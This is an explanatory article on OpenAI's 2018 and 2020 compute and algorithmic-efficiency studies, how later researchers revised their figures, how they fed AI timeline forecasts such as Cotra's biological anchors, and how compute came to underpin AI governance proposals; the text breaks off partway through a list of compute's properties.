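# The influence of OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and "AI and Efficiency" on AI forecasting and governance

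## What OpenAI's two studies measured

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) and its 2020 companion, *AI and Efficiency*, are short empirical studies of the compute used to train AI systems. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run such a system. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. *AI and Efficiency*, by Hernandez and Tom Brown, measured how fast the compute needed for one fixed result was falling. Forecasters have since built on these figures to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The figures are also part of the background to compute governance, the use of compute's supply, tracking or measurement to steer AI development. Its best-known tool is the compute threshold, an amount of training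 compute above which a legal or voluntary duty applies.

Both studies came from OpenAI's Foresight team, one of the company's safety teams. Hernandez explained the team's purpose in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Its members, mostly former physicists, wanted to understand the science underneath machine learning and the field's large-scale trends, and to inform decisions by policymakers, researchers and industry. Hernandez thought that people who call AI the most important technology and people who distrust speculation tend to talk past each other. A measurement gives both groups evidence to argue from, and sometimes a trend to extrapolate.

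"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), produced by the same team, covers how much a system improves with more compute, which the two studies leave out. It presents scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute.

### Counting the compute

Training a neural network means showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. This is all arithmetic, so one can count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or about 10^20 FLOP. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because they expected it to correlate most closely with how powerful the best models are. They also focused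 on compute because algorithmic innovation and data, which matter too, are hard to track.

They had two ways of counting, and AlexNet shows both. AlexNet is the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. One image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each step counts as two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times the work of merely classifying it. Counting operations therefore gives:

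1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The inputs are rounded and really multiply out to slightly more.) The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet took five to six days on two GPUs, graphics chips that happen to suit neural networks. Each could perform at most 0.00158 petaflop a second, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that real training achieves a third of the maximum:

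2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two results differ by less than a tenth. The gap was wider for a Google project that searched automatically for network designs, where the results were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For Google's translation system, OpenAI had to include a factor of about 32 because the production model was trained on far more data than the published one. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, and in most cases checked the figure with the people who had built the system.

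An error of that size hardly shows on a range this wide. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, which gives a doubling time (how long a growing quantity takes to double) of 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. Moore's law, the old regularity by which computing power doubles about every two years, would have yielded a factor of seven. Better chips therefore explain little of the rise. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel, and from their employers' willingness to pay for them. (The post originally gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, quoted it at the time, and some early commentary uses that number.)

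In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI published an addendum to "AI and Compute" that added older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and found two eras. The compute used to train AI systems doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. The booms and busts in AI funding barely show in the data, though the estimates for the older systems are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Sastry and his colleagues also asked governments to fund more academic research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities.

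The trend is based on 15 systems selected because they were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed very little compute, among them the Transformer, the design behind later language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero took roughly 20,000 times as much. The method also leaves out most of the experiments that lead up to a final model, which can account for most of the compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models.

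### How the trend fared

OpenAI made no firm forecast, but warned against being confident that the growth would stop soon. In 2018, however, Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told a House committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware.

Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gave reasons to doubt that expectation. It estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach its limit in five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it once did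 on the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey therefore concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

Carey also estimated when the trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Using a median estimate of the brain's compute, this comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. That might be enough for adult human intelligence if someone had a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. This is a big assumption, and the brain estimates range from 200 to 70 trillion petaflop/s-days.

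The same trend could support optimism or pessimism about AI progress. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel considered pessimism the more natural default. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated both how much progress each unit of it produced and how long the growth could last. Garfinkel noted that in other sciences, people nearly always see fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. The standard example is drug research, where spending grows exponentially but the flow of new drugs does not. Faster growth in compute would still bring human-like abilities sooner if some known quantity of compute were nearly sufficient for them, but Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of that case convincing. Hernandez, who had discussed the question with Carey and commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, did not claim much more in 2020. Hernandez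 called the result "a modest update towards more progress" and conceded to Koehler and colleagues that progress would slow if the trend had been driving it and then stopped.

Carey and Garfinkel both expected the compute trend to end, and it did, before budgets would have forced it to. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the trend with the language model GPT-3. When GPT-3 was released in 2020, a model on the trend would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, and GPT-3 had used about 3,600. Lohn and Musser estimated that, at cloud prices, training one model on the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would have cost a larger share of GDP than the Apollo program did in its peak year, and by June 2026 more than the whole US GDP. If compute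 per dollar doubled every two years, that last point would be delayed only until May 2027. CSET also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model on the trend would have occupied every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser were right that OpenAI's trend line would not hold, but less right that progress would come to rely on better algorithms and narrower applications rather than on scale. Scaling continued at a lower but still very high rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is a little short of Carey's brain milestone, and it came in the seventh year rather than by the middle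 of the fourth. If OpenAI's original trend had continued, a run of that size would have taken place in the autumn of 2022.

The most thorough revision of the 2018 figure is by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Using a dataset of 123 systems, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. They counted compute in essentially the same way as OpenAI, and when they limited the data to OpenAI's period they got 3.7 months, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 6.2 that contains both OpenAI's figure and their own 5.7 months. The difference came from the later years. They preferred the explanation that a few rich companies started a separate line of very large models in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, over the explanation that a single trend slowed down. The large models used about a hundred times more compute than the rest,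 and their compute then grew more slowly. On this explanation, a single trend line fitted to both groups and ending in 2017 would be too steep. They admitted that they had chosen which models belonged to the large group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.

| Estimate | Systems covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | roughly 10× |
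| Sevilla and colleagues | milestone systems, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | very large systems only, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Over five years, tenfold annual growth in training compute leads to 32 times as much compute as fivefold growth. The fivefold rate may not last, because part of it comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects these to reach about nine months around 2027, a length beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense.

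Later estimates have undercut the 300,000-fold increase more than the growth rate. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/250 of the figure OpenAI used. The estimates may differ because AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, and an estimate can include or exclude the compute used for that play. With Epoch's figure, the increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is only about 1,400-fold. The early growth rate still holds without AlphaGo Zero, because Google's design search of November 2016 used about 4,700 times as much compute as AlexNet on the same list, which works out to a doubling every four months.

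### The same accuracy for less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A count of compute alone cannot show whether each operation accomplishes more than before. Machine learning researchers usually report a new record accuracy without accounting for the compute used, so a reader cannot tell whether a better method or more compute produced it. Hernandez and Brown instead compared neural networks by the compute needed to reach the same performance, much as computer scientists compare sorting algorithms by the number of steps needed to sort a list.

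"AI and Efficiency" measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. OpenAI trained the later networks on the same images, mostly using public code, and counted the compute each one used until it matched that score. OpenAI calculated this compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the set.

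EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself had needed. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass used half as much compute. The compute required halved every 16 months over seven years, so efficiency grew about 1.68-fold a year. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over those years. Hernandez and Brown credited several ideas, including sparser connections and automated design search, but ran few experiments to separate their contributions.

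The 44-fold gain is sensitive to how the models were trained. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes over the training data, although it was within a third of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four. The halving time is less sensitive, since even the drop from 44 to 30 changes it by less than two months.

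A bigger worry for forecasters is that the 16-month halving time comes from image recognition and may not hold for other tasks. A second, harder target on the same photographs gave almost the same figure, 17 months. In translation, however, the Transformer matched an earlier network with 61 times less compute after only three years, so the compute required halved every six months. Gains in Go and the video game Dota 2 were faster still, but they were measured over a year or less and came from single research groups, and Hernandez and Brown treated them as a different regime. OpenAI said it was unclear how far any of these rates would apply to other tasks.

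### Effective compute

If researchers have more compute and each unit of it does more, the two gains should multiply. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that it took quite a while to work out what the product meant. The paper calls it effective compute, which is roughly training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A thought experiment makes this more precise. Researchers scale up the methods of 2012 until they reach the abilities of 2018, using a larger network, the extra data it needs and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." The question is how much more compute this would take than training the 2018 systems did.

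For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in compute by the efficiency gain up to 2018, which was 25 rather than 44 because EfficientNet did not exist yet:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

"AI and Efficiency" describes its combined estimate as the most speculative part of the paper. That caution is justified because the 300,000-fold increase in training compute comes from a program that plays Go, while the 25-fold gain in efficiency comes from networks that label photographs.

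Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought 25 was probably too low. Translation had improved faster, and nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach AlexNet's level with as little compute as possible. Their main reason was that the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Before a breakthrough, reaching the same result by enlarging older methods might have taken a hundred times more compute, or might have been infeasible. They guessed that an older game-playing network, scaled up, could have needed over 1,000 times the compute to match AlphaGo at Go. Researchers can't observe such gains by retraining old models, because the old models never reach the newer result. They can estimate the gains from scaling laws, and later researchers tried this for language models.

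Hernandez told Arden Koehler and colleagues in an interview that a "first order model", one that counts only compute or only algorithms, "is kind of doomed." Koehler objected that the 25-fold gain in efficiency was far smaller than the 300,000-fold growth in compute. Hernandez replied that the 25 was a lower bound, sometimes too low by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and that because the two factors multiply, doubling either has the same effect. CSET drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same two numbers, concluding that compute had mattered more and that efficiency was not improving fast enough to make up for a slowdown in spending.

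This disagreement is partly about what to compare. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about seven in the 300,000-fold increase in compute, and a 25-fold gain from algorithms is large compared with that. The remaining factor of about 40,000 came from buying more chips and running them together. Even the generous version of Hernandez's correction, 25 times 1,000, is smaller than that. But a budget cannot grow tenfold a year for long, so Hernandez and Brown expected their result to matter more in the long run than in the next few years, if efficiency kept improving at a similar rate.

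## Forecasting AI timelines from compute and algorithmic progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and forecast when a developer could first afford that much, counting better algorithms as extra compute. The estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding of a 44-fold gain in training efficiency for image recognition, and it turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast.

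### Biological anchors

Cotra began with the compute that a transformative model would need if developers trained it with the methods of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much calculation it took to produce one. This question has several reasonable readings, which Cotra called anchors. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report gives the median and the weight for each:

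| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
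| Neural network, long horizon | the same network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | all the nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The three neural network anchors get most of the weight. They assume a network that does about as much calculation per second as the brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it needs. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the network must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. The lifetime anchor closely resembles the brain milestone that Carey calculated in 2018. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because human designs are rarely as efficient as nature's, and partly because it implied a good chance that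 existing amounts of compute were enough.

The second half of the model forecasts what a developer can afford. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit that Cotra justified with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, up to a ceiling that depends on the anchor. Before any of the limits apply, effective compute therefore grows each year by:

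1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (price) × 1.3 (algorithms) ≈ 2.4

Comparing this growth with the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The model did not extend the trend in "AI and Compute". Cotra expected training runs to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Together, the first two factors above give less than a doubling each year, compared with a tenfold annual increase in OpenAI's trend. The model did explicitly draw on "AI and Efficiency".

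### How Cotra used the efficiency figure

Cotra wrote in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Scott Alexander reprinted the passage in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective on the forecast. Cotra relied mainly on the finding in "AI and Efficiency" that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. "AI and Efficiency" also supplied a 13-month halving time for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. Cotra's other source was a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

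Cotra then assumed slower progress than the main source had found, for two reasons. First, image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't work on one directly, and any gains would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, such a model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra warned that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would want to adjust the figure towards faster progress.

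Hernandez and Brown leaned toward thinking their figure understated progress, mainly because it left out breakthroughs. Cotra treated breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress, so the two positions do not flatly contradict each other. But over ten years, Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time cuts the compute needed about 180-fold, compared with about 14-fold for Cotra's 1.3-fold annual gain.

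### Where the forecast went wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI systems do part of the research that improves the next systems. By Alexander's account, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander used the comparison to identify where the models had gone wrong. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured 3-fold. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the models.

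Suppose that transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than GPT-3 had. The time to close that gap is:

12 / log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Of the ten-year error, nearly four years came from Cotra's downward adjustment of Hernandez and Brown's estimate of algorithmic progress, about five from relying on that image-recognition estimate, and little more than one from compute growing faster than assumed. The assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, with 1.3-fold from algorithms, leaves about 2.8-fold from compute. At that rate of compute growth, the gap would have closed in 18 years with Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted 1.68-fold gain and in 13 with Epoch AI's 3-fold gain.

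Crox's own numbers are further apart than Alexander's, with assumed growth of 2.5-fold a year and measured growth of about 12-fold. Both measured figures include the same 3-fold gain from algorithms, but Alexander's uses 3.6-fold growth in compute and Crox's uses about 4-fold. The 2.5 comes from Davidson and is close to the 2.4 that Cotra's inputs give after 2025. Alexander's assumed growth of 3.6-fold may include the faster growth that Cotra expected before then, or it may be a slip, since Alexander gives the same number for measured growth in compute alone. With Crox's numbers, the gap closes in 30 years at the assumed rate or 11 at the measured rate, and algorithms still account for about three-quarters of the error.

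Epoch AI's numbers account for only part of the shift to 2030 in Crox's run of Davidson's model, though Alexander attributes the 2030 result to them. Faster growth alone moved Crox's result from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on a rough judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

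Some critics had noticed early that the algorithmic forecast was weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent time on the wrong things and had based that forecast on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and objected that Cotra had entered the rate as a single value instead of a range. Using a single value made the whole forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

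Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had rejected the method altogether. He distrusted the biological anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, just as the invention of the aeroplane made it possible to buy in 1920 what no budget could have bought in 1900. Alexander judges that no such break had come by early 2026. The nearest candidate is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. One Epoch AI estimate equates that change with a tenfold gain in training compute, or one of the twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because researchers would find better methods first if existing ones would take that long. That conclusion has held up better than his reasoning about paradigms.

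### Measuring algorithmic progress again

By the time of these retrospectives, researchers had replaced the 16-month figure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu again used ImageNet, but fitted a statistical model to the published results of many networks rather than retraining a few. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months, and that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress as more compute. So the 16-month figure probably understated the pace of algorithmic progress even in image recognition.

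Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law in which error falls as a model gets more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and more data. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

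L is the model's error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since a base year. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The rates g and h measure how quickly better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms increase effective compute at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The central estimate of this halving time was 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. At 8 months, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 3, and by about 22,000 over the whole period.

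The formula makes the strong assumption that algorithms improve with the date alone, by the same factor for every developer and model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took improvements out of a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the Transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language processing before it. Adding published estimates for the changes they could not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

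They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a stricter one it needed 29 times as much. If this widening continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the Transformer's advantage becomes 352-fold. A correction to OpenAI's own scaling laws also pays off more at larger scale. In 2022 DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers following those laws had been training models that were too large on too little data. The total comes to:

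352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

This is about 2.1-fold a year, and the two gains that grow with scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer was a single invention, from 2017, but developers gained more from it with each larger training run. In a measurement like Ho's, this appears as steady algorithmic progress. The rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all include one further improvement, worth a constant factor of two. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to Transformers without the improvement.

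If this is right, forecasters cannot treat compute and algorithms as independent factors and multiply them. It would also weaken Hernandez and Brown's expectation that efficiency would matter more in the long run, once budgets could no longer keep up with the growth in compute. Gains that depend on larger training runs would slow along with budgets. However, the evidence comes from small experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap.

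*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, builds on these results and estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, which matches Cotra's figure. If the estimate is correct, Cotra was not far off about the core algorithm but missed the gains from other sources, though a forecast of effective compute depends on the total gain.

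### Better data

One of those sources is better training data. The essay illustrates this with nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. The essay roughly estimates that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, better use of the chips by 2.5 and better data by 8.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training different combinations of typical public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP of compute, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is close to Hernandez and Brown's result, which also came from training runs that are tiny by current standards.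 It also fits Gundlach's finding that progress is slower at small scale.

In a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, a contributor to several of the published estimates now attributes most of the gains to data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet an efficiency gain of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between them. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such figures overstate the small model's efficiency because they leave out the compute used to train the large one.

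The essay's best guess for overall progress is nevertheless 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than most earlier estimates, partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Little data on post-training is public, and the author admits that the guess could change from one day to the next.

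| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Cotra | assumption for a transformative model | about 1.3× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image recognition | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models at the largest scale, compared with LSTMs | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
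| Epoch AI's newsletter | all training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

### OpenAI's loss record

Outside researchers have struggled to narrow these ranges because leading companies often keep their training compute secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data of a different kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. The models were measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, so lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about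 0.91 and a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct next word or fragment.

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

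The change of pace does not show whether algorithms suddenly began to improve faster, because OpenAI released the scores without the compute behind them. Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training FLOP. A LessWrong user, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. Consistent with this, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The ratio of seven is therefore high in large part because the baseline was unusually slow. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set, taken from its own code, is small.

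OpenAI's models also improved a great deal through post-training during the flat stretch, which shows how much the measure leaves out. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) found that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with equal log-perplexity still improved on benchmarks about half as fast as the best such models did overall.

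### Effective compute in current models

Timeline models still use effective compute, but they now often include how its growth can speed up further growth. In Davidson's model, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of AI research, which speeds up algorithmic progress. METR's Thomas Kwa reduced a later model of AI research automation, the AI Futures model, to eight parameters. His simplified version, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

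The strength of this feedback depends on how much efficiency a given amount of research yields, and the Epoch AI essay finds two errors with opposite effects in earlier estimates of it. Some assumed that efficiency grows threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, research has been more productive than they assumed, which makes runaway progress from software alone more likely. But these estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. If new ideas improve efficiency only at larger scale, automated researchers would have to wait for more compute, as human researchers do. The essay concludes that a software-driven explosion is still possible but less likely than its author had thought.

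## How compute became a basis for AI policy

OpenAI wrote its two studies partly for governments. The 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute" asked for more academic funding. "AI and Efficiency" recommended funding compute specifically, so that universities could reproduce and extend the work of companies. It also recommended that policymakers measure AI systems more closely, including how quickly their efficiency was improving, to better judge what an AI capability would cost to deploy and how that cost would change. Neither study proposed regulating compute, which was suggested later, partly by the same people.

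### Compute for universities

Both recommendations had appeared a month before "AI and Efficiency", in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could support their claims about safety and privacy with evidence. The report cites "AI and Compute" as an earlier call for governments to fund academic compute. Its 59 authors include Girish Sastry, who led the 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute", and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director.

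The main argument had shifted from cost to verification. Brundage and colleagues wanted people with no financial stake to be able to check companies' claims. Academics with enough compute could rebuild a commercial model and test it, develop open alternatives, or find out whether a system needed as much compute as its developer reported.

The footnote that cites "AI and Compute" also lists a proposal for a National Research Cloud, which John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had published in March 2020. That proposal grew into the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute and began as a pilot in January 2024. The footnote shows that Brundage and colleagues saw OpenAI and Stanford as asking for the same thing, but not that Stanford got the idea from OpenAI. Etchemendy probably knew OpenAI's figures, since he and Clark both sat on the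 steering committee of a report that had published them three months earlier. Still, there is no documented evidence that OpenAI's advice influenced the NAIRR.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that at least one AI company account in great detail for all the compute used in a single project. There was no standard way to do this. Chips calculate at different levels of precision, projects mix several kinds of hardware, and many start from a model that someone else has trained. Better accounting would help auditors, who might notice that a company owned far more compute than it had reported using and ask what the rest was for. Brundage and colleagues did not want to make such accounting compulsory, because they were unsure it would work.

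### The AI Index

Clark and Etchemendy both worked on Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI for policymakers, journalists and the public. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) included OpenAI's trend in its highlights: "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." The sentence leaves out that the figure came from a small selection of very large training runs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, posted the highlights of the AI Index (2019) on its AI policy site with the same wording.

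At least one later summary misstated the figure. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2020), a former IBM executive, summarised the Index on his blog and wrote that AI *performance* had been doubling every 3.4 months, when the figure referred to the compute used to train AI systems.

Clark served on the AI Index's steering committee while working at OpenAI, and Koehler and colleagues credit him as a co-author of the extended version of "AI and Compute". In October 2019, the Index brought together more than 150 experts for a workshop on measurement in AI policy. Recent editions of the Index take their compute data from Epoch AI's much larger database instead of from OpenAI.

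### Governing AI through chips

One reason OpenAI gave in 2018 for studying compute was that it is "unusually quantifiable". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same property part of a case for regulation, and argues that compute is the easiest input to AI for governments to control. Girish Sastry, who had also contributed to "AI and Compute", was still at OpenAI at the time. The paper cites "AI and Compute" only for the role of graphics chips in the rise of deep learning, and takes its growth figures from Epoch AI. It cites "AI and Efficiency" as evidence of a weakness in its proposal.

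Their case rests on four properties of compute:

- **It is detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that satellites can usually see.
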